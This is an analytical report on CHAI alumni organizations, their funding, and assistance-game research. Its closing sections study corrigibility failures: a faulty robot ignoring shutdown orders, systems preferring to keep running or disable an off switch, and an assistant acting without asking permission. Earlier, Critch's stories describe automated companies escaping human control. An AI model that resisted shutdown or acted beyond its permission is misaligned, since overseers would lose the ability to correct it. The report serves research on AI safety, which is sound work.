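Computational social choice is the study of algorithms for making group decisions. Preference learning and research on robustness to changed conditions share the lowest score on the full list. Interpretability gets one of the highest scores even though it starts from the same simple setting as preference learning, so the number of people involved doesn't explain the difference. Critch mostly judges a field by how he expects people to use it. He thinks companies will use preference learning to design products and advertisements, whereas interpretability could let institutions that rely on AI check on one another.

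His score for human-robot interaction slightly qualifies this criticism. Much of CHAI's work on assistance games belongs to that field. He would like most AI researchers to move into it, because it makes them think about real people and their vulnerabilities. He therefore objects to the narrower project of learning what a user wants, and to treating success at that as enough to make the world safe.

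### Why one aligned system per person might not be enough

Critch's argument begins with the premise that companies profit from knowing what their customers want, so he expects them to pay for much of the research on preference learning without encouragement. He scores the field's neglect at 5 for 2015 and 1 for 2020, and forecasts 0 for 2030.

This is persuasive for preferences that show up in sales, but less so for those that customers can't easily express or check. The misleading chatbot in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, for example, pleased customers until they learned the outcome, so a company that measured only immediate satisfaction would have had little commercial reason to fix it.

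Critch argues that progress in alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner, leaving countries less time to agree on treaties about them. Once a company has a powerful system that does what an individual user wants, he argues, the company will face economic, social and political pressure to sell it. He expects such systems to spread widely, and calls this the "alignment revolution".

He then predicts that society would become too complicated and fast-moving for people to follow, let alone control. Other algorithms would have to do the monitoring, and somebody would have to decide which rules they enforce. He accepts that people could in principle agree to slow down, but he doubts that existing law is good enough to manage such an economy. He also thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people who haven't studied the questions can't tell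 whether the answers are reasonable.

Scale makes the problem harder. Critch asks how safe a single operation must be if AI systems will perform it a million times and one failure could be disastrous. For even a 55 percent chance that nothing goes wrong, each operation must be about 99.99994 percent safe. The calculation treats failures as independent. If one fault caused most of them, fixing it would remove most of the risk, but a developer who had tested the system only a thousand times might never have seen the fault.

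Critch advises researchers to prepare for what he calls governance demands, meaning public pressure for AI to have certain effects on society or avoid others. A company can easily dismiss a demand that nobody knows how to meet, but a regulator has a much better case for requiring the company to meet it if researchers have already published a method. He considers this preparation the most important way for a computer scientist to reduce the risk of extinction.

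### Could aligned systems help people cooperate?

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, challenged several of these steps in comments on Critch's post. One of his points was the standard case for alignment, which is that AI systems may become much more capable than people and pursue things nobody wants, and that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to cause that outcome, even if other problems remain.

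Christiano also questioned the claim about timing in an exchange about robustness research, suggesting that developers weigh reliability against other qualities. If a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, research that raises reliability from 5 to 7 would allow it to release a slower and safer system. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that one can treat it as the only factor. If the company always waits for a reliability score of 7, the same research changes the release date but doesn't make the released system safer. Neither offered data on how companies decide, and Critch's assumption seems too strong for a market in which companies also compete on price and speed.

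Christiano's most important reply was that aligned systems could help people coordinate, for example in negotiating and drafting agreements. He argued that organizations as well as individuals could use alignment techniques, and that systems representing individual people could take part in markets and democracies. If society became too complicated to follow, each person would have a capable adviser to help them understand it. Christiano agreed that better institutions were among the most important things to work on, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to build them.

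Critch replied that giving everyone more power to get what they want doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up society's destruction. He wants AI systems to "fit into" society, which requires a suitable structure as well as a suitable objective. Outsiders should be able to see what a system is doing and judge that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise its mere existence gives them something to fight over. He granted that a perfectly aligned system might redesign itself to reassure outsiders, since that would serve its user, but he would rather developers build in these features from the start.

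The disagreement depends partly on whether people fail to cooperate because they lack good advice or because they can't trust one another. Christiano's reply is strongest when they lack good advice. Two governments that misjudge the cost of a war, for example, would benefit greatly from honest, well-informed advisers. If both already know the cost but neither can verify the other's promises, better private advice helps less. Critch's interest in transparency makes most sense in this case, because each adviser can recommend a treaty but can't prove that the other side's system will keep to it.

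In the same discussion, Daniel Filan objected that the post was too favorable to demands for governance in general. Many regulations are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies influence a regulator to keep out competitors. He argued that how a governing body works matters more than how many people have a say in it. This is a fair criticism of Critch's advice, because a method that makes rules easier to meet also makes it easier to impose bad ones.

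### Failure without a single culprit

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several concrete stories of extinction, which the 2020 post had lacked. "Multipolar" means that many powerful parties are involved. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, then finishing his doctorate at CHAI, contributed to the central concept.

A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue if someone disturbs one participant, and it doesn't depend on who performs which part. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, they soon catch up, and different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to keep one member away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

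In Critch's main story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it begins to replace the managers. Companies that refuse it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and electricity until they can operate without input from people.

For a while people receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

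Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because every version includes competitive pressure to produce more. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one company's system might not be enough. Society would also have to reduce the pressure or introduce ways of doing business that reward cooperation. He also values work on individual systems, and says both kinds of intervention are arguably necessary.

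In another story, two countries use AI to watch for attacks, and each announces that it will respond to an attack with total destruction. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that hasn't happened, and the resulting war kills everyone. The outcome is much the same whether a machine launches the weapons or officials launch them on its advice. The disaster would be less likely if the detectors were more accurate, or if the two countries had a relationship that didn't rely on such threats.

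Critics replied that the Production Web depends on ordinary misalignment. They argued that a company's system that really served its shareholders would warn them that they were about to lose control, and would not let them run out of oxygen. The objection is reasonable, since Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training. A weaker version of the story could still hold, in which each board knowingly accepts less oversight because its rivals have done so, while wishing that all of them would stop. The systems would then be following instructions, at least at first.

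Whether competition would push people out also depends on how much keeping them involved slows a company's growth. Suppose a company that reinvests all its profits has grown 1,000-fold. A rival with the same rate of return that spent 5 percent of its profits on human needs would have grown about 700-fold and would still be a serious competitor. If waiting for human approval halved the rival's growth rate, it would have grown only about 32-fold, to 3 percent of the other company's size. Companies may therefore be able to look after people and stay competitive, even if they can't do so while keeping people in charge of decisions. Governments could change this result by requiring every company to accept the same delay.

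These posts focus on the structure of relations among people and machines, whereas the assistance game centers on inferring a person's preferences. Critch asks which institutions, incentives and forms of transparency would keep a society with many AI systems safe. His later work addresses similar questions and includes research with Russell on societal-scale risks and essays on the boundaries between agents.

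Critch hasn't rejected preference learning altogether. In the 2021 post, he reports that Russell thinks a technological society has to learn human preferences through its combined behavior. On this view, the Production Web fails partly because an entire economy has learned the wrong objective. But Critch doesn't turn this into a model in which a group of companies or machines infers what people want, so his multipolar work addresses a different problem under the definitions used here. The 2020 agenda has mixed grades because preference learning is one of its 29 directions.

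### From a video game to healthcare

Critch founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay. The Org, a directory of companies and their staff, dates Critch's role there from December 2021. In 2022 the company planned to build a video game to serve as a test environment for AI safety. A game would have suited Critch's research well, because many people and many AI systems can share one game world, and researchers can let things go wrong in it without endangering anyone.

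The company has since turned to medicine and trades as HealthcareAgents. The Org lists Critch as chief executive of HealthcareAgents from January 2024, which suggests the change happened around then.

In his Foresight Institute profile, Critch lists the company first among projects "intended to help humanity navigate the development of increasingly advanced AI technology". He also lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he apparently still sees the company as part of his work on AI risk. He doesn't explain in the profile how healthcare serves that aim.

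His October 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* links to the post on multipolar failure, and the two subjects are plausibly connected. In the Production Web, companies keep growing after they have stopped serving people. A healthcare company would find that harder because its business depends on living patients. This would be a reason to prefer healthcare to many other industries, but one small company can do very little about competitive pressure in the rest of the economy.

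The latest known evidence of the company's activity is from March 2026, when HealthcareAgents' *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* was online. The form offers patient advocacy and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States, and identifies Encultured as the parent company. It also lists several other names that the company was trying out in advertisements, including BayesMed and CureWith, so the business was probably still at an early stage. The form doesn't include the number of clients or any results.

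The grades are for research, so they don't apply to a waitlist form. Judged by the services it offers, the company works on a different problem from the assistance game. Nothing on the form suggests that the company's software treats a patient's goals as uncertain or chooses its questions to learn about them. A patient advocate does have to find out what a particular patient wants, however, which would bring Critch back to the case of one person and one system.

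## Funds, services and meeting places founded by alumni

Critch's two other ventures, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), mostly help other people do research. The three grades of continuity apply to work that states a problem and studies it, not to grants, desks or travel accounts. For these organizations, the relevant questions are whom they pay, host or bring together, and whether people working on assistance games got more from them than others did. Support for CHAI doesn't answer the second question, because much of CHAI's research isn't about assistance games. Funding for a particular project on assistance games would be stronger evidence.

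### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI gives university research groups things that universities are slow to provide. In a 2023 call for new partners, it offered free help with buying equipment, software and food, an Uber account for travel, and experts to support research. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* says such a service is useful because academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help.

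Critch founded BERI about six months after CHAI opened. A grant proposal by BERI (2017) dates its incorporation to February of that year. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Critch was then on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help launch both organizations, and he became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018. His own profile lists him as working full-time at CHAI from 2017, perhaps because he counts the work he did before his appointment. On either account, he set up BERI while he was helping to build CHAI rather than after leaving it. He ran BERI as a volunteer and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. His Foresight Institute profile puts his current involvement at about an hour a week.

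BERI's first jobs for CHAI were small. CHAI arranged its 2017 workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when Berkeley's own staff weren't available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer to take over the center's website from Smitha Milli, who had built it and was about to start her doctorate. She told BERI that the help left her more time for AI safety. Milli and Dragan later wrote the comparison of literal and pedagogic robots, so some of that time may have gone into assistance games, but nobody can trace a particular paper to it.

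BERI also proposed hiring engineers to develop "AI virtual assistant software" with the center and to turn theoretical algorithms into working programs. The assistant software comes closer to CHAI's central idea, because an assistant that has to find out what its user wants is an obvious application of the assistance game. However, the proposal doesn't mention hidden goals or CIRL, and the software could have used some other method.

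BERI asked for $403,890, about 60 percent of it for the work with CHAI, and Open Philanthropy granted the full amount. More grants followed. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, records in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* that Open Philanthropy paid for machine learning engineers in 2019 because conversations with professors and students had persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. The table lists grants to BERI for the benefit of CHAI and two related laboratories.

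| Group | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Contractors, and BERI's core staff (July 2017) | $403,890 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | Machine learning engineers (January 2019) | $250,000 | Good Ventures |
| CHAI | Machine learning researchers for one year, other support for two | $705,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator | $1,126,160 | Good Ventures |
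| CHAI | Stipends, software and computing for interns over two years | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| InterACT Lab, Berkeley | Support for Dragan's laboratory | $59,400 | Open Philanthropy |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | Support over three years (September 2024) | $30,000 | Good Ventures |

The five grants for CHAI total $2,985,050, more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave to start the center. Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT received $10,000 a year. The table understates what Open Philanthropy gave to Dragan's laboratory, which also benefited from a separate gift to Berkeley.

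BERI's help went disproportionately to CHAI, though largely because a donor had chosen CHAI. Assistance games don't appear in any of the stated purposes, and a student could use an engineer or a computing cluster just as well to study adversarial robustness as to study them.

BERI also used to make grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donated about $5 million to its grants program in December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By March 2018 the program had awarded $1 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, including $800,000 toward a permanent venue. Other awards went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and an association of AI researchers. The timeline lists no award to CHAI, which was receiving BERI's services instead.

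CHAI is now one of BERI's many partners. In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and more than $8.26 million in grants for 2025. It was also advertising for a part-time assistant to help Fisac's laboratory at Princeton with research operations, publications and outreach. The job paid $35 to $50 an hour for ten hours a week, or between $9,100 and $13,000 over the initial six-month term. The assistant would support the laboratory's work on racing filters as much as its work on signaling robots.

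### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds in which a panel advises a wealthy donor, usually Jaan Tallinn. Its method, Andrew Critch's S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), lets a donor hand decisions to several advisers without forcing them to agree.

An applicant first needs a small early award called a speculation grant. Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses the people who can approve one, and SFF says that more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. The panel members, called recommenders, then state how much good they think each further amount of money would do at each organization, which economists call a marginal utility function. It usually falls as the amount rises, because a group's first $100,000 may pay for its best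 researcher and the fifth $100,000 for a nicer office.

The recommenders discuss their numbers and revise them. Meanwhile, the donor rates the recommenders in much the same way, by stating how much he values letting each of them direct more money. Software uses both sets of numbers to simulate many ways of delegating the budget. The donor can adjust the results before choosing the final grants.

In an invented and simplified example, a donor has $400,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. He values letting Ana direct a first, second and third $100,000 at 10, 8 and 3, and letting Ben do so at 9, 7 and 5. The four highest values are 10, 9, 8 and 7, two for each recommender, so Ana and Ben each get $200,000 to direct. The next table shows how each of them values giving a first and second $100,000 to three applicants.

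| Invented applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance-game laboratory | 10, then 7 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 3.5 |
| Security group | 0, then 0 | 9, then 4 | 4.5, then 2 |
| Shared office | 6, then 4 | 6, then 4 | 6, then 4 |

Ana gives all her money to the laboratory because she values its second $100,000 at 7 and the office's first $100,000 at only 6. Ben gives $100,000 to the security group and $100,000 to the office. The laboratory gets $200,000 even though Ben thinks it is worthless. If the donor had followed the average scores instead, the office would have received $200,000, and the laboratory and the security group $100,000 each.

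The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that its system is meant to generally favor projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite all of them. In the 2025 round, the recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio came to $667,000 even though two or more recommenders publicly disowned it. The method therefore favors unfashionable research that has one convinced supporter on the panel, so an assistance-game laboratory would not need to persuade a majority.

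The numbers remain useful after the donor's budget has run out because they describe what further money would do. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives other donors suggestions for funding beyond the level Tallinn funded.

### Where the money went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2.01 million in late 2019, in the first round listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, but SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million because some early awards had exceeded the final recommendations. All the rounds from 2019 to 2025 total about $146 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside breakdown, puts AI's share of the 2025 money at 86 percent.

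For 2026, SFF estimated total funding of $20 million to $40 million. It planned to announce the main round in September and three smaller rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, by the end of November. Because the total includes these smaller rounds, a growing total won't necessarily mean more money for AI research.

Four of the recommendations for 2025 concern organizations in this report or ones closely related to them. FAR.AI's was for $919,000, and a collaboration between BERI and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had one for $141,000. The Center for AI Safety's was for $289,000, but the center had already received an early award of $433,911, which replaced the smaller sum. Its separate Action Fund had a recommendation for $772,000. BERI was also the receiving charity for two other recommended projects, the Oxford China Policy Lab ($719,000)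 and the ILINA Program ($369,000).

SFF's list does not include CHAI, Hadfield-Menell's group, Fisac's laboratory or Encultured AI. University laboratories were eligible, since the list includes one at Cornell and one at Toronto. But these omissions are poor evidence that the panel disliked assistance games, because SFF says it lists only most of the recommendations, and some groups may never have applied.

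Critch's role as designer and adviser does not mean he chose the grants. None of the nine recommenders who agreed to be named founded a group covered in this report, and SFF changes the panel from round to round. One of the nine was Nate Soares. "The Off-Switch Game" discusses his work on shutdown and tries to improve on it.

FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 award from the "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated panel member that SFF uses alongside its human recommenders to allocate money according to everyone's average values. That was nearly a fifth of all the money allocated through the synthetic recommender in the round. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from this source and $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the three recommenders on one specialized track. This suggests that FAR.AI had moderate support from many panel members, while the institute had strong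 support from a few.

Most of FAR.AI's award also depended on other donors. SFF had already paid $200,000 and promised the remaining $719,000 at 25 cents for each dollar FAR.AI raised elsewhere. To receive the full amount, FAR.AI had to raise $2,876,000 by 30 September 2026.

### FAR.AI's workspace, meetings and money

Gleave's organization, whose own research has mostly moved to adversarial robustness, opened FAR.Labs in March 2023 as a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety. *What's New at FAR.AI* reports that it had about 40 members by the end of that year, including staff from AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and MATS, which trains new safety researchers. Members get desks, meals and a weekly seminar. They must work on AI safety or a related issue but don't need an interest in assistance games.

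FAR.AI held two workshops in 2023 for about 150 participants in total. Nearly all of them attended the New Orleans Alignment Workshop. It took place just before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so that researchers already in town could hear about work on safety and find collaborators. The workshop may have introduced some participants to the assistance game, but its purpose was to attract more people to AI safety as a whole.

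The clearest joint project with CHAI was the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, also in 2023, which FAR.AI ran with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Russell convened it with Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The participants issued a statement with technical and policy recommendations. Russell and his former student at FAR.AI were working together on international agreement about the risks of AI, and this work did not require the assistance game.

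*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that FAR.AI received during 2025. The principal supporters were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and an AI Safety Fund backed by an association of AI companies. SFF's recommendation of $919,000 was at most about 3 percent of the total. The total is more than five times CHAI's starting grant, although some of the commitments may also cover several years.

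FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, and support at least 20 fellows a year. It also wanted to hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two and expand them to new regions, including Asia. It listed robustness, deception and formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, as examples of research it would expand. It did not list reward learning, Gleave's main subject when he founded the organization. The announcement was written for donors and isn't a complete research plan, but FAR.AI clearly did not intend the new money for a revival of assistance games.

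### Shared advisers and board members

The same people appear in several of these organizations. Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, is the only adviser listed on FAR.AI's *Team* page. FAR.AI's board consists of Gleave, Berzins, Sawyer Bernath, Bri Treece and Lawrence Chan. Bernath began running BERI in 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. He posts on the same forum as sawyer🔸 and describes himself there as BERI's former executive director. He says he is now BERI's secretary and a member of its board, and FAR.AI's treasurer.

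| Person | Connection with CHAI | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Nitzberg | Executive director | Adviser to FAR.AI |
| Sawyer Bernath | Ran BERI, which supported CHAI | Board member of BERI, FAR.AI and SecureBio |
| Adam Gleave | Former doctoral student | Chief executive of FAR.AI; board member of three other organizations |

Gleave lists the three other boards on his home page: those of the Safe AI Forum, the London Initiative for Safe AI and METR, which measures what AI models can do. The Safe AI Forum is a separate organization, so its work shouldn't count as FAR.AI's.

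SFF's 2025 recommendations include METR and the three organizations on whose boards Bernath sits (BERI, FAR.AI and SecureBio). Some overlap would be likely even if nobody favored a friend, because SFF supported more than 80 organizations that year in a small field, many of whose members live in or near Berkeley.

A seat on a board is also weak evidence of intellectual influence. Board members typically approve budgets and appoint the chief executive, and an adviser may be consulted every week or hardly ever. These links make it easier for CHAI and FAR.AI to hear about each other's work and recruit each other's people, but they did not keep FAR.AI working on assistance games. Joint research, such as Russell's papers with Gleave, is better evidence of influence.

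## Why the agendas diverged: five explanations tested

Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT and Fisac's at Princeton have each returned to the assistance game in a recent paper, but most of their work is about something else. FAR.AI and Encultured AI have stopped working on the game almost entirely. At least five explanations are plausible, and each should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
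|---|---|
| Assistance games are too hard to compute | Work on them should revive when better algorithms appear |
| Their safety argument fails | Founders should cite its flaws, or look for another route to corrigibility |
| Language models changed the system to be made safe | Subjects should change after language models spread, at CHAI too |
| Funders and employers wanted other work | Money for assistance games should be scarce |
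| The founders already had other interests | Their papers from CHAI should already cover the later subjects |

More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same person. Critch and Gleave have both argued publicly for the subjects they chose. We found no comparable explanation by Hadfield-Menell or Fisac, so we can only infer their reasons from dates and papers.

### Are assistance games too hard to compute?

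In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) gave two reasons for the small amount of research on assistance games. The system has to plan while unsure of the goal, and it needs a realistic model of how people respond to it. Their team, which included Russell and Dragan, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier researchers had solved games with fewer than 20.

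The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human has a blueprint of a house. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. The pair earns 1 point for placing or breaking a block correctly and loses 1 for doing so incorrectly.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. They paired each trained assistant with a simulated human and had the pair build 1,000 houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

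| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | — |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. One of the adjustments was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

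AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on the score for each move and the position that follows. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and the search uses those estimates. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search.

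The choice of simulated human also mattered. The researchers recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, then built a model that imitated those recordings and also planned ahead. After ten minutes it had finished 75 percent of a house, compared with 80 percent for real people. A model that only maximized its reward had finished 99 percent, so it was a poor simulation of a person.

In the final test, participants built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with an expert human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the human expert 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them.

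This is good evidence that a large assistance game can produce a useful helper, but not that the game beats RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with methods that correspond to earlier stages of language-model training. They left RLHF out partly because a rater would struggle to judge a single move, such as a step to the left. They also solved only the assistant's side of the game. The simulated human follows a fixed policy, so they didn't compute how she should teach. For language models, they propose treating messages as moves, having one model play a user with a hidden task, and having another judge whether the task was done.

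Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, approached the computation from theory. In each of T rounds, the human learns her current goal and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. A policy for the human assigns an action to each of N goals, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each of the human's actions. If the human has Mᴴ actions and the assistant Mᴬ, there are

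(Mᴴ)ᴺ · (Mᴬ)^(Mᴴ)

pairs of policies. With ten goals and ten actions each, that is already 10²⁰, far too many to try one by one.

Their main theorem provides learning algorithms for both players whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and which guarantee that

(1 − 1/e) · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward obtained) ≤ Õ(T^(3/4))

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.632, and Õ omits logarithms and, here, the dependence on the number of actions. Because T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, any gap between the players' average reward per round and 63.2 percent of the best pair's reward shrinks toward zero if the players are below that level. Reducing the bound on this average gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code before they start, the bound on the total gap improves to about √T, and the same reduction takes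 about 100 times as many rounds.

The proof treats the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs a human action with the response it will get, and the human picks the best item for her current goal. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has many good ones. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient algorithms for such problems come within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best menu. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. So although solving every such game exactly is infeasible, a reasonable approximation can be computed efficiently.

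The assumptions are fairly demanding. The human's goal can change between rounds, but the sequence of goals is fixed in advance, so the assistant can't influence what she wants. The assistant learns the reward after every round, which in a home would mean an honest rating of everything it did. The human also has to follow an algorithm. If each has ten actions, the main bound guarantees nothing for roughly the first 600 million rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If they agree on a code, this falls to about 100,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

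Both results came years after the founders had chosen their subjects. In 2021 or 2022 a new professor could reasonably have thought the game too hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described it in 2026 as intractable in general, so they looked for a class they could solve. That fits the computational explanation for Fisac. The evidence for a revival is weaker. Hadfield-Menell's group published the first form of its dialogue method in 2024, before AssistanceZero, and FAR.AI hasn't returned to the game. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to deter Gleave's organization, since it spent two years on Go programs without finding a defense that held.

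### When uncertainty does not produce deference

In the off-switch game, a robot's willingness to be switched off comes from its uncertainty about what the human wants. Within a year after the game appeared, Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a programming error can break that link.

In his example the robot chooses between a cautious action, always worth 1, and a bold one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The bold action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, while the robot considers both values equally likely. The human can recommend an action, but the robot decides.

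Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has written 2 + 52θ by mistake. The faulty robot values the bold action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. The fault and the bad value of θ coincide 5 percent of the time, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

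A shutdown instruction doesn't help. The faulty robot can treat it as evidence about θ, but no value of θ would make the robot prefer shutting down. The mistake is in the formula that contains θ, and the robot is certain about that formula even though it is uncertain about θ. The theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" doesn't apply, because it requires the robot's beliefs to be correct.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey the instruction. The human can now ask for the cautious action and order a shutdown if the robot begins the bold one. This yields 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, so it is of no use. Offering exactly what the robot would otherwise have earned is better, but it will then avoid the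 switch if doing so brings even the slightest benefit.

Any design can fail if someone implements it wrongly, so it is fairer to compare designs by how much each has to get right. Carey argues that an agent that defers because it is uncertain needs a correct prior and a correct family of reward functions, whereas a hard-coded off switch might need only one small, verified module. His own examples show that such a module isn't sufficient, but the comparison still raises a difficulty for the assistance game, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which something else has gone wrong.

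A second objection, the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without a sign error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a system that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The system starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. It then rules out blue paperclips, which leaves two theories.

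Suppose a system considers two theories about which product to make equally likely, and values the right product at 10 and the wrong one at 0. Guessing is then worth 5 on average. If the system expects people to achieve something worth 7 after switching it off, it will prefer being switched off to guessing. But it can also keep running, find out which theory is right, and make that product, worth 10. A system that can learn more will therefore prefer to learn before acting. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors noted a version of this in 2016, writing that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch.

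If the system ends up with the right goal, its resistance to shutdown may do little harm. The danger is that its goal could still be wrong after it has seen all the evidence. For example, its designers might have made it care about people's favorite color but not about whether they want paperclips, so it asks for the color and then fills the universe with red paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concludes that uncertainty about the goal makes no progress on shutdown, because people need the switch only when the system's final goal is wrong, and then the system won't let them use it.

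Astral Codex Ten published three replies from Russell, along with Yudkowsky's answers. In one, Russell argued that a method for learning values is real progress over writing them down by hand, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said such a method helps a system get the goal right and doesn't help anyone stop a system that has got it wrong. In another reply, Russell argued that a system that starts from a weak prior and updates gradually would still allow itself to be switched off.

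The essay argued that nobody knows how to make a modern AI system play an assistance game. Russell's remaining reply was that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, since AlphaZero is partly an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky accepted that such programs can pursue simple goals in a world their programmers fully describe. AssistanceZero, an extension of AlphaZero, later supported both claims, because it plays an assistance game but does so in a block world with exact rules and exact scoring.

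Researchers at CHAI found a further limit in the original off-switch game, which assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. That assumption is least likely to hold for the powerful systems that worry people most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) lets each player know something the other doesn't.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant obtains code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

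| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs anything. On version 1.0, permission is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. Each version comes up half the time, so her overall average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

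The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The four outcomes are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. Even though both players are rational and want the same thing, the assistant runs legacy code without giving her a chance to stop it.

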